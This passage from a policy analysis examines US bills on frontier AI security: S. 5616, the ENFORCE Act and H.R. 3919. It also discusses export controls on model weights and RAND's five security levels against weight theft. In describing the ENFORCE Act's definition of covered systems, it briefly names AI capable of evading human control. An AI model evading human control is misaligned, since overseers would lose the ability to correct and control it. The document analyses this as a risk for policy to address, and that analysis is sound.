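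CISA could move quickly by adopting existing guidance, since the bill lets it draw on best practices in joint cybersecurity bulletins. But there is reason to doubt that it would, because CISA is also responsible for the rules under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment on a later proposal, points out that the 2022 law still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it.

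A bigger problem for security is the condition that a model be "accessible to users in the United States". Read literally, it excludes a model that is still in training or is finished but unreleased. A thief could take the weights before release without the developer having broken any duty under the bill. On the same reading, the developer would have no duty to guard a model that the office had prohibited as too dangerous to release, because nobody outside the company could use it.

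A court would probably try to avoid reading the bill to cover a model only after its release. The bill regulates anyone "seeking to deploy" a covered model and forbids deploying covered models that the Under Secretary has prohibited. Neither rule makes sense under that reading. The definition of a developer also includes someone who is only starting a training run. These provisions suggest that "accessible" should mean something like "intended for American users", which would cover the company's chatbot during training.

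Even on that reading, the bill would not clearly cover a model that a company built only for its own use, for instance to speed up its research. It would cover one only if the company's employees counted as "users", a word the bill doesn't define. The senators could have avoided the problem by applying the access condition to the deployment review and basing the security duty on compute and purpose alone.

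### Chips, cloud services and data centres

Within a year of enactment, the Under Secretary would also issue know-your-customer standards for companies that rent out computing power over the internet and for sellers of certain advanced chips and computers, identified in the bill by export control number. These businesses would have to record each foreign customer's name, its internet address if it had one, where it would use the product, and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The standards would also cover privacy, how long businesses keep the records, and how they identify and report customers or transactions that could threaten national security.

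The framework had proposed customer checks more generally, with particular attention to foreign customers. The bill's narrower version has an obvious loophole because it treats any entity organised under American law as a United States person. A foreign government could set up an American company and rent computing power through it, and the standards would not require the provider to ask who was behind the company.

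The owners of very large data centres would have to report their names and the location of each facility. A data centre qualifies if its machines have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Dividing the model threshold by this speed shows how long such a facility would need to train a covered model:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

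Training runs below full theoretical speed, partly because chips sometimes wait for data. At 40% of that speed, the same run would take about 29 days, so the threshold captures places where a developer could train a covered model within weeks.

The definition does not cover every data centre where a developer could train such a model. One with a tenth of the capacity would need about 116 days at full speed, or 289 days at 40%, and its owner would not have to report it. A developer might also spread the work over several smaller sites, because the definition counts only machines that are physically together. Owners of the largest facilities would not have to disclose what their customers were training, and the bill drops the framework's requirement that developers notify the government before they start. The government could therefore easily miss a training run, even though it would know where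 the largest facilities were.

Like the framework, the bill sets no security standards for data centres, so a developer using rented machines would have to get the necessary protection from its provider by contract.

### Penalties and money

Anyone who failed to comply with a provision that applied to them would face a fine of up to $1 million per day, the bill's main penalty for failing to secure model weights. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court to enforce the requirements. Only someone who knowingly deployed a model that the office had prohibited could face prison, for up to ten years.

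The fine depends on whether the developer followed the rules. A company that ignored CISA's standards could owe the full amount even if nobody had tried to break in, while one that implemented them would owe nothing if a skilled attacker still stole its weights. This is a sensible way to penalise poor security because a developer may never discover a theft, but it makes the quality of the standards very important.

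The bill authorises $50 million for the office but does not specify a period. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. None of the money is for CISA, which would have to write the weight-security standards within its existing budget.

The office could hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on appointments and pay, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. Eight named agencies, including the NSA and the Department of Energy, would each lend it at least one employee for a year or more. The schedule would be demanding. Commerce would have 180 days from enactment to set up the office, which would then have about six months to produce its evaluation, rubrics, standards and regulations. During the same period, the President would have to nominate an Under Secretary and the Senate would have to confirm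 the nominee.

### Supporters and critics

Two advocacy groups welcomed the bill immediately. One was the Center for AI Policy, whose executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, called it "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation" in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024). He liked that it combined a 90-day deadline and a presumption of approval with strict enforcement. He accepted that it had come too late for that Congress and urged the next one to build on it.

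His claim about cost is too strong. Developers would have to pay for the evaluation and for security, and 90 days is a long delay in a race as close as the one Amodei described. The better defence is that the delay would apply to all developers except foreign companies that kept their models out of the American market. Because of that exception, American developers could lose some of their lead abroad, though the deadline would limit the loss.

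Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology policy, also supported the bill. MacKenzie, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, highlighted its protections against foreign cyberattacks and quoted the group's president, Brad Carson, who called it a "bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress". MacKenzie also wrote that the bill would guard against misalignment as well as misuse, which overstates what the office could do. The office would study unforeseen risks and report on them to Congress, but it could not require a test for misalignment or prohibit a model because of it unless the misalignment also created a CBRN or cyber risk. MIRI had made the same complaint about the framework.

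Critics of government review before release made further arguments in 2026, when the Trump administration was considering its own scheme. The Institute for Law & AI reports that officials considered mandatory licensing modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Most of the critics' arguments also apply to the review process in S. 5616, although they were not discussing that bill.

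*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that certification gives a false sense of security. Developers have full access to their models and still cannot eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact, so it is unclear how a government programme could certify a model as safe. Under S. 5616, the Under Secretary would judge only whether a developer had sufficiently mitigated five kinds of risk, not whether a model was safe in general. The argument still has some force, because safeguards against misuse also fail in ways that developers don't foresee, and customers might trust those safeguards too much after a favourable review.

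AEI also objects that established companies can absorb the cost of approval more easily than startups can. The bill's compute threshold largely addresses this, since few startups could afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. The sponsors also included a nonbinding statement that new requirements should not bar new entrants. The objection is stronger for startups that build on someone else's model. A startup that fine-tuned a large open model and released the result would apparently have to run the same evaluation as a company with thousands of times its budget.

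The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) recommends that Congress instead give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute at Commerce, so that CAISI can evaluate frontier models in partnership with their developers. The paper notes that the major developers have generally not objected to giving the government access for this purpose. It argues that frontier AI made it cheaper to exploit computer systems that were already insecure, so the right response is much better cybersecurity.

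This argument is persuasive for software, because the owner of a vulnerable system can often repair it once someone finds the flaw. It is less persuasive for biology, where developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than fixing a program. Voluntary testing also doesn't prevent the theft of model weights. The call for better cybersecurity supports a provision like section 7, since an AI company's own network is one of the systems that needs defending.

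The administration has since tried the voluntary approach. Brooks Pierce's *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's summary, describes an executive order that asks developers to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the NSA leads the programme, which evaluates the models' offensive cyber capabilities. The programme burdens developers much less than a review of up to 90 days that can end in a prohibition, but they can decline to take part, and the tests don't cover biological or chemical weapons.

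Whichever approach Congress chose, the evaluator would need enough staff. Under one scheme, CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that such a scheme binds developers only to the extent that the agency can keep pace with new models. The office in S. 5616 would have more power because it could prohibit deployment, but it would first have to complete a review and notify the developer on time, so a staff shortage could leave that power unused.

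Developers might also challenge a prohibition in court. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis, supports restrictions on releasing dangerous models but examines the risk that courts would reject them under the First Amendment or administrative law. A developer might argue, for example, that its weights are speech and that the government was preventing their publication. The bill's deadlines and written explanations would help the government show that it had treated the developer fairly, and the limit to five risks would help it argue that the restriction was narrow. The duty to protect weights looks easier to defend because it governs how a company guards its files, and the bill separately allows the company to publish them unless the Under Secretary has prohibited the release.

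## The ENFORCE Act of 2024 and export control of model weights

While the four senators were collecting comments on their framework, a group in the House proposed using export law. On 8 May 2024 Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced H.R. 8315, the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act, or *ENFORCE Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024). It would let the president require American companies to get a licence before sending a dangerous AI model abroad. Unlike the senators' proposals, it would identify those models by what they can do, and its first example is help with CBRN weapons.

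The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls dual-use goods and technologies, those with both commercial and military uses. BIS could already block exports of the most advanced chips. But the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) argued that BIS lacked clear authority over AI systems themselves, and that a leading American company could therefore sell its most powerful system to China without applying for a licence.

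The committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May, according to its announcement, *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024). LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024) lists eight Republican and four Democratic sponsors. The bill may have been easy to support because it gave the executive branch a power without requiring anyone to use it. In June, members of both parties pursued a similar aim through a proposed amendment to the annual defense bill, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Proposed NDAA Amendments Could Increase Export Controls, Sanctions on China* (2024). H.R. 8315 still lapsed on 3 January 2025 without a vote in the full House, and FastDemocracy's *ENFORCE Act* (2024) lists the committee vote as the last action.

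### A definition based on capability

The bill defines a "covered artificial intelligence system" as one that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security and foreign policy, or that someone could foreseeably modify to do so. The first of its three examples is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for experts or non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. The other two are automated cyberattacks and the evasion of human control.

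The drafters took most of this from Executive Order 14110, including the rule that safeguards do not exempt a model. But they changed the definition in several ways:

- The order's definition covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters. The bill has neither condition, so it could cover a small model trained only on genetic sequences, which the senators' compute threshold would miss.
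- The order's weapons example mentioned only non-experts. Adding experts makes sense in a law about exports, because foreign weapons programmes already employ specialists.
- Under the order, a model qualified if someone could "easily" modify it to have the dangerous capability. "Foreseeably" is broader, since a modification can be difficult and expensive but still foreseeable.
- The bill also covers a system that "can reasonably be expected" to have such capabilities, for example because it performs as well as a model in which they emerged unexpectedly.

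The last change reduces the need to test each finished model. If one company's model were found to give serious help with weapons, the government could treat a rival's equally strong model as covered without waiting for test results on that model.

However, this definition is temporary. Within 365 days of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to replace it by regulation after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The bill requires them to consider "technical and non-technical factors", including those that would best promote national security, but does not require them to keep the weapons test, so the final definition could rely on compute or some other criterion instead.

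The bill also doesn't specify who would test a model or how much help with a weapon is "substantial". These gaps are less serious than they would be in a law that imposed duties immediately, because developers would have no new duty until the president imposed a licence requirement, which could identify the covered models more precisely.

### How a licence works for a file

Export controls cover technical information as well as physical goods, and sending a file abroad electronically can be an export. Suppose an American developer wants to put a copy of its weights in an Indian data centre to serve customers there. Under the ordinary system, it would go through these steps:

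1. It checks whether the weights are on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an export control classification number. In 2024 there was no entry for the weights of general-purpose AI models.
2. It considers the destination, the recipient and the intended use, because an item may need a licence for one country or customer but not another.
3. If the weights need a licence, it looks for a licence exception, a standing permission for certain exports that meet set conditions.
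4. If no exception applies, it applies to BIS, which can approve the export, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as limits on who may open the file.
5. After the transfer, the Indian recipient may need permission to send the weights to a third country (a reexport) or to give them to someone else in India (an in-country transfer).

The ENFORCE Act would let the president require a licence for a covered system even if export law did not otherwise control it. The 2018 Act already gave the government similar power over nuclear explosives and chemical and biological weapons, and the bill would extend that power to software that might help someone make them.

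The 2018 Act also treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. BIS generally treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If a developer in San Francisco gave a Chinese engineer on a work visa access to controlled weights, the developer might need the same licence as it would to send the file to China. An engineer with a green card would not count as a foreign person.

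The deemed-export rule could affect AI companies every day, since they employ many foreign researchers, but the ENFORCE Act leaves some doubt about whether the rule would apply to model weights. The rule covers technology and source code, while the bill includes weights in its definition of an AI system, which it calls a "software or hardware implementation" of AI. The Secretary of Commerce would have to decide whether weights count as technology or source code.

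When a foreign customer uses a chatbot over the internet, the weights stay on the developer's machines, so a licence requirement that covers only the export of weights would not stop a foreign weapons programme from using the service. The bill would also let the president require licences for "other activities" by Americans that may support a covered system's development or use, which could include selling access to it. The committee's own examples were American researchers working in Chinese laboratories and American companies collaborating with laboratories linked to the Chinese military.

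### Authorised transfers and theft

An export licence controls only what a model's owner chooses to do with it. If foreign hackers copied the weights from a server in California, they might break export law and several other laws, but the developer would not have exported anything just because its defences failed. The ENFORCE Act does not set a cybersecurity standard, tell any agency to write one, or require developers to report break-ins. The senators' later bill was much stronger on security because it would have required developers to implement CISA's standards.

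A licence could still improve security indirectly. BIS could make good protection a condition of sending weights abroad, and a company that had to control foreign employees' access would need to know who could open the weight files. The committee suggested that BIS could require leading laboratories to run security checks before working with certain Chinese partners. But a developer that kept its weights in the United States and let only Americans use them would have no export to license, however weak its security was.

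The bill could be read more broadly. Its "other activities" include those that may support the design, development or operation of a covered system, and the wording is not expressly limited to foreign projects. A president might try to require a licence, with security conditions, for training or running a covered model inside the United States. That would greatly extend the reach of an export law, and a court might well reject it. The committee presented the power as a way to stop transfers and restrict work with foreign laboratories.

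The bill would also do little to stop someone in the United States from using a model to make a weapon, because an American company could sell covered weights to an American buyer without exporting anything. The bill treats weapons capability as a reason to keep a model away from foreign adversaries, who are only part of the danger the senators had in mind.

### The objection from open-model developers

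The ordinary licensing process does not work for open models, because a developer that posts weights for anyone to download cannot name the recipient or the destination. If it needed a licence for every country, it would have to get permission before publishing the weights or keep them closed.

*AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*, an article in the trade-law newsletter WTTL, reported an objection from The Register, a technology news site, that the bill could discourage developers of open models. Businesses and universities that build on published weights also have a stake, because they depend on developers being free to publish new versions. The bill could affect publication even if BIS never refused a licence, because a developer might spend months training a model without knowing whether the final definition would cover it.

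McCaul told the committee that the bill gave BIS flexibility to design controls on closed systems "without stifling U.S. innovation or affecting open-source models". The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank that supported the bill, pointed out in *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China* that the bill itself imposed no controls and only settled that BIS's authority extends to the weights of covered systems.

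The think tank is right that enactment alone would not have stopped anyone from publishing a model. But the introduced bill contains no exemption for open weights, so McCaul's assurance depended on how officials would use their discretion. The bill's definition of covered systems ignores safeguards and counts foreseeable modifications, so it fits open models particularly well, because anyone who downloads the weights can modify them. Export rules generally exclude published technology and software, but the bill would allow licences even for items "not subject to control", which could weaken that protection. The committee may have added an exemption when it amended the bill, though LegiScan lists the introduced version as the latest text.

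The sponsors could have written an exemption for open models into the definition. Leaving it out kept the option of controlling a very dangerous open model before its release, when a control could still work. That choice is defensible, but it isn't the one McCaul described. In July 2024, the NTIA also favoured keeping the option of restricting open models.

### Commerce's rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced its own controls on model weights under the Export Control Reform Act, which McCaul's committee had considered too unclear for the purpose. Its press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), describes a rule that mostly concerned chips but also required licences for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule weakens the committee's claim that BIS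 had "no way" to respond without the bill. But BIS never enforced the rule, so the courts had little occasion to decide whether it had the authority.

The rule's preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cites an intelligence assessment that AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. It gives the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that supplies protocols and helps with troubleshooting. But BIS based the control on compute. A new entry on the Commerce Control List, 4E091, covered closed weights trained with at least 10^26 operations, regardless of what the model could do. The "E" marks the entry as technology, which settled, for this rule, the question about deemed exports that the ENFORCE Act had left open. BIS exempted some deemed exports, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains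 in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

The licence requirement applied worldwide, and *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says BIS would presume denial for most applications. But an exception let companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries send weights almost anywhere except to countries under an arms embargo. The rule also covered certain weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, which carries the regulatory text, the rule warned cloud companies that they risked aiding an export violation if they helped train a controlled model for a company based outside the favoured countries and the weights later went abroad without a licence.

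BIS expressly excluded open weights, as McCaul had promised to do. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open one, even if they exceeded the compute threshold, because a foreign government could download something better. The rule would have covered fewer closed models as open ones improved.

BIS also set a threshold for closed models made by training an open model further. Perkins Coie explains that the rule controlled such a model only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. If a company added 5 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 3 × 10^26, the rule would not control the result, because the extra training would be about 14% of the total.

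*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exemption undermined the controls, but also that nobody can meaningfully control weights after publication and that the First Amendment protects code as speech. If the goal was to compete with China, the exemption was more reasonable than the essay suggests, because the rule would still have protected any lead that closed models had. The exemption was harder to justify as part of a rule meant to limit access to weapons of mass destruction. It would have exempted a very dangerous open model, and could have exempted a closed model with unusual skill in biology if the best open model performed better overall.

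The rule went further than the ENFORCE Act on security. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that BIS would allow companies to store the most advanced American weights abroad only under stringent conditions. In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, BIS lists requirements for cybersecurity, staff, supply chains and ownership, among others. These conditions would have been binding, but they did not apply to weights stored in the United States, so a company that met them abroad could still have lost the same weights from its US headquarters.

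Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The ENFORCE Act would not have prevented this, because it would have authorised controls without requiring them, and a new administration could have dropped them just as easily.

The announcement did not remove the rule, which had formally taken effect in January. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to determine whether the press release counted as a rule. Pillsbury says companies have to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but had withdrawn it by mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News'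 *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had described the plan as rescinding parts of the January 2025 rule. Ten months after the announcement, BIS had not completed the formal repeal.

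## The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act of 2025

On 11 June 2025, a month after the Commerce Department said it would drop its export rule, four House members introduced H.R. 3919, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill addresses theft rather than exports. It would direct the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" of strategies for defending dangerous AI models against foreign states and other well-resourced thieves. Congress enacted a revised version that December, without the weapons test described below.

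The lead sponsor was Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican who chaired the House Intelligence subcommittee on the NSA and cybersecurity. Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, joined him, as did John Moolenaar of Michigan and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the leading Republican and Democrat on the House's China committee. Senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young introduced a Senate version. Kelly's office described it as a plan for NSA "security guidance" in *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*.

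### Which AI the playbook would protect

The bill defines "covered AI technologies" as advanced AI with critical capabilities that, in the NSA Director's judgment, "would pose a grave national security threat if acquired or stolen". Its first example is a system that matches or exceeds human experts in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters. The other examples match or exceed human experts in cyber offence, autonomy, persuasion, research and development, and self-improvement. The definition has no compute threshold and covers both government and private models.

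H.R. 3919 links weapons capability to theft more directly than any other bill, because it addresses what would happen if a thief had the model. S. 5616 would have made developers protect any model above a compute threshold, whatever it could do, while the ENFORCE Act used weapons capability to define which exports the government could license.

The bill also compares the model with experts, whereas the executive order's test was whether a model lowered the barrier for non-experts. The comparison with experts suits the thieves the sponsors had in mind, because the bill defines "threat actors" as nation-states and other highly resourced actors, which usually have specialists already. The Director could still cover a model that helps only beginners, since the bill lists expert-level systems only as examples.

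To decide whether a particular chatbot qualifies because of its biological abilities, the Director would need to know several things:

- How well does it perform without its safeguards, at which tasks, and compared with which experts?
- What could the likely thief already do? An expert-level model adds more to a programme with ten virologists than to one with a thousand, and it adds little if the thief can download a comparable open model.
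- Does the thief have the hardware to run the model, and would it pass the weights on?

The NSA is well placed to answer questions about potential thieves, but AI developers hold most of the evidence about their models. The bill gives the NSA's Director no power to demand that evidence. The Director would instead review industry documents, interview experts, hold roundtables and visit AI facilities. The bill exempts these activities from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires advisory committees to meet in public, so companies could speak more freely, though they could also decline to take part. The bill also doesn't require the NSA, whose expertise is in signals and codes, to consult the agencies that know most about biological or nuclear weapons.

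These gaps matter less than they would in a regulatory bill. The Director could write advice for a class of future models without ruling on each one, and a mistaken ruling would not expose any company to a fine.

### What the playbook would contain

The bill lists five elements:

1. Vulnerabilities in advanced AI data centres and at developers capable of producing covered AI, with a focus on those that ordinary computer systems rarely have.
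2. Components and information that would help a thief develop such AI, including models and "core insights" about how to train, run and engineer them.
3. Strategies to detect, prevent and respond to cyber threats.
4. The levels of security, "if any", that would require substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing highly advanced AI.
5. An analysis of what that involvement would look like, including a hypothetical project to build covered AI in a highly secure government environment.

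The second element goes well beyond weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 RAND study of the same problem by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, reports that better algorithms have cut compute needs at about the rate MIRI had given, so a rival that stole the techniques could save years of work. Techniques are harder to guard than weights because a company can keep a weights file on a few servers, while techniques are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and an employee can give them away in conversation. The study's main remedy is to divide the work so that few people know all of it, which slows research.

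The third element is oddly narrow because it mentions only cyber threats, even though the bill defines theft to include the work of insiders. The bill expressly mentions staff vetting only in the fifth element, as part of the hypothetical government project. The NSA could still advise private developers about insiders, because the first element extends to "other security challenges".

Within 90 days of enactment, the Director would send the House and Senate intelligence committees a progress report with an outline of the remaining work. A final report would follow within 270 days of enactment. It would need one unclassified version for people such as developers and another for the public, and it could have a classified annex. The playbook's general guidelines would be in an unclassified part, and its detailed methods and intelligence assessments could go in a classified annex.

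This arrangement could keep the most useful material from the people who need it. A company defending itself against a foreign intelligence service would most want to know how that service breaks in, and the NSA is most likely to classify that information. The bill does not give cleared employees of AI companies access to the annex, though the NSA might be able to share parts of it under existing arrangements. The bill also does not require the NSA to update the playbook.

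Under a final clause, nothing in the fourth element authorises or requires "any regulatory or enforcement action". The sponsors probably attached this disclaimer to the fourth element because that element mentions government oversight. The disclaimer does not cover the other four elements, but this makes little difference, since none of them gives the NSA power over a company.

### RAND's five security levels

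The bill requires the Director to work with a federally funded research and development center that has studied how to secure AI models against states. Such centers are independent research organizations that work for government agencies under long-term contracts. The bill does not name one, but the description fits RAND, which runs several and examined this problem in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report's six authors include Jeff Alstott, who had testified to the Senate in 2023. RAND's Meselson Center did the work with donors' money rather than through one of the federally funded centers, but that is unlikely to matter for a clause meant to draw on existing expertise.

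The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of AI companies. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting a company's outdated software to bribing its staff, and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. They defined a security level (SL) for each class. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Example of an attacker | Some of the measures it adds |
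|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | A hobbyist who tries the same trick on thousands of companies | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | A skilled hacker looking for an easy target | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | A disgruntled employee | Restricted software for handling weights, a programme to detect insiders |
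| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | An intelligence agency that can run over 100 such operations a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | One of the few operations to which such a state gives its full effort | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

The SL4 limit on outgoing data works because weights are so much larger than the answers a model gives. RAND puts frontier models in the terabytes. Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out at most 1 megabyte per second. Copying it would take:

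2 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 10^6 bytes per second = 2 × 10^6 seconds, or about 23 days.

The same connection could carry about a million characters of English text per second, enough for a great many users, and still give the security team weeks to notice the theft. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and too harmful to legitimate use.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the levels designed to stop states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND therefore offers the levels as benchmarks rather than a formal standard.

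RAND also does not specify which models need which security level. The bill's definition could help by identifying the models whose theft would be most dangerous. But the bill does not require the NSA to match capabilities with levels, so the playbook could include the same advice for a model with expert weapons knowledge as for one that is unusually persuasive.

### Security that needs the government

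A year before the sponsors introduced the bill, RAND provisionally addressed its fourth element, concluding that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community.

A later draft shows where that help might be necessary. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public. To withstand it, a developer would keep its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. Its buildings would follow rules written for facilities that hold classified intelligence, including shielding against stray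 signals that could reveal data.

Construction and equipment mostly require money and time, but vetting staff is harder for a private company. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of checks, which they call the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances. They leave open whether these checks are enough. If not, they suggest that developers might need classified contracts, information from the government or a new law. Vetting is therefore a strong candidate for the government involvement that the fourth element covers.

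The government-secured project in the fifth element would address this directly. The bill would have the NSA describe the project, considering security clearances, access controls, counterintelligence, emergency plans and the protection of model weights, but would not authorise anyone to build the facility.

Such a facility would suit models used for internal research better than models sold to customers. A developer could train a model there and use it internally, which is the main case Thiergart and colleagues consider, but selling access to the model means putting its weights on machines that customers can reach. In 2024 RAND believed that off-the-shelf tools and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Government ownership would not change that, nor would it give commercial AI chips the security features that Thiergart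 and colleagues found missing, which chip makers need years to add.

### How well developers protect their weights

The most recent overall estimate, from the mid-2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, is that leading developers' security is "broadly equivalent" to SL3. SL3 is not designed to stop states, and is well short of the level needed to stop the bill's threat actors. Lisa Thiergart gave a slightly lower estimate in an undated talk, *Security*. She thought most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4.

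Neither estimate comes from a published audit, and Thiergart stressed that companies do not disclose this information. Outsiders also don't yet have an agreed way to check it. *AI Security Priorities* by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) lists developing methods for auditing AI companies' security among the ten most important priorities. The paper draws on interviews and a workshop with specialists from industry, government and civil society.

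*Closing the AI Security Gap* supports its judgment partly with recent lapses at Anthropic. On the day of the Mythos Preview model's limited release in April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly reached the model through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. The company had also accidentally exposed information about the model and the source code of its programming tool. These incidents suggest weaknesses in routine security, but using a model without permission is different from copying its weights. The essay also credits Anthropic with at least one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run.

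Anthropic writes in its safety roadmap that it must "quickly and dramatically improve" in several areas, including preventing the theft of its models. It has since built the restricted computing clusters that Amodei described in November 2026, so the mid-2026 estimate may be somewhat out of date for that company. Other developers may be further behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that security varies across the industry and that some developers had made no public security commitments.

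The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing news reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence of safety against states, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

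### The sponsors' case on China

The sponsors presented the bill as a way to keep the United States ahead of China. LaHood told Fox News that America had only "a short lead" in AI and that China was working every day to replace the United States, including by stealing data (*Rep. LaHood says new AI bill directs NSA to create 'security playbook'*). In their joint press release, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (Josh Gottheimer's office, 2025), the four members talked about espionage, economic strength and the global balance of power. None of them mentioned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although expert ability in those fields is the first example in the bill's definition.

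Some of the sponsors' claims went beyond the bill's text. In the press release, they promised to protect AI systems "by implementing cybersecurity standards", but the bill would not require anyone to implement a standard. LaHood told Fox News that the bill focused partly on restricting investment in China, a subject it does not mention.

Their main evidence was the Chinese company DeepSeek, which they accused of using illegal distillation to copy insights from American models. Later findings make the claim of large-scale distillation by Chinese companies more credible. In September 2026, the NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six China-based firms had used distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A joint November report by the House Homeland Security Committee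 (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. Moolenaar co-led that investigation, so the report is not independent support for his bill.

The bill covers distillation because its definition of theft includes the "exploitation of public interfaces". But distillation is better evidence of commercial copying than of a weapons threat. Safeguards that block dangerous biology requests also limit how much dangerous biology someone can learn through distillation, but they do not limit someone who steals the weights. The DeepSeek case shows that Chinese companies want American AI capabilities. This makes attempts to steal weights more plausible, but does not show that any have occurred.

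### Advice without duties

A company could read the playbook and do nothing. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that developers have strong incentives to do little more than they do now, that voluntary action has limits, and that the government shows no sign of compelling more. Strict security also slows research and makes recruitment harder, and advice does not reduce the competitive pressure that Amodei described. Gekker and colleagues propose public investment in protections that companies cannot justify commercially, but H.R. 3919 authorises no money. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells AI security services and could profit from such spending, and they disclose this conflict.

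The objection is strongest for the lower levels. SL1 and SL2 consist largely of established industry practice, so a developer that has not reached them probably lacks the will rather than the knowledge. At SL4 and SL5, experts disagree about what works, and the NSA has evidence about state attacks that developers cannot get elsewhere. Good advice could keep a willing company from spending heavily on the wrong defences. The advice would help most if the NSA included enough of what it knows in the unclassified version.

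The lack of duties also made the bill easier to pass. Patrick Coyle, who follows security legislation on his blog, pointed out that it created no regulatory authority and authorised no spending, which removed much of what might worry Republicans. Coyle (2025), in *Review*, thought the playbook could become a starting point for requirements in a later Congress less opposed to regulation. This is plausible because Congress could require developers to follow an existing NSA document instead of waiting for an agency to write standards, as CISA would have done under S. 5616. It would work only if the document were specific enough for an inspector to check compliance, but the bill asks only for "general guidelines and best practices" in the part that developers could read.

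## How the NSA playbook became law without its weapons test

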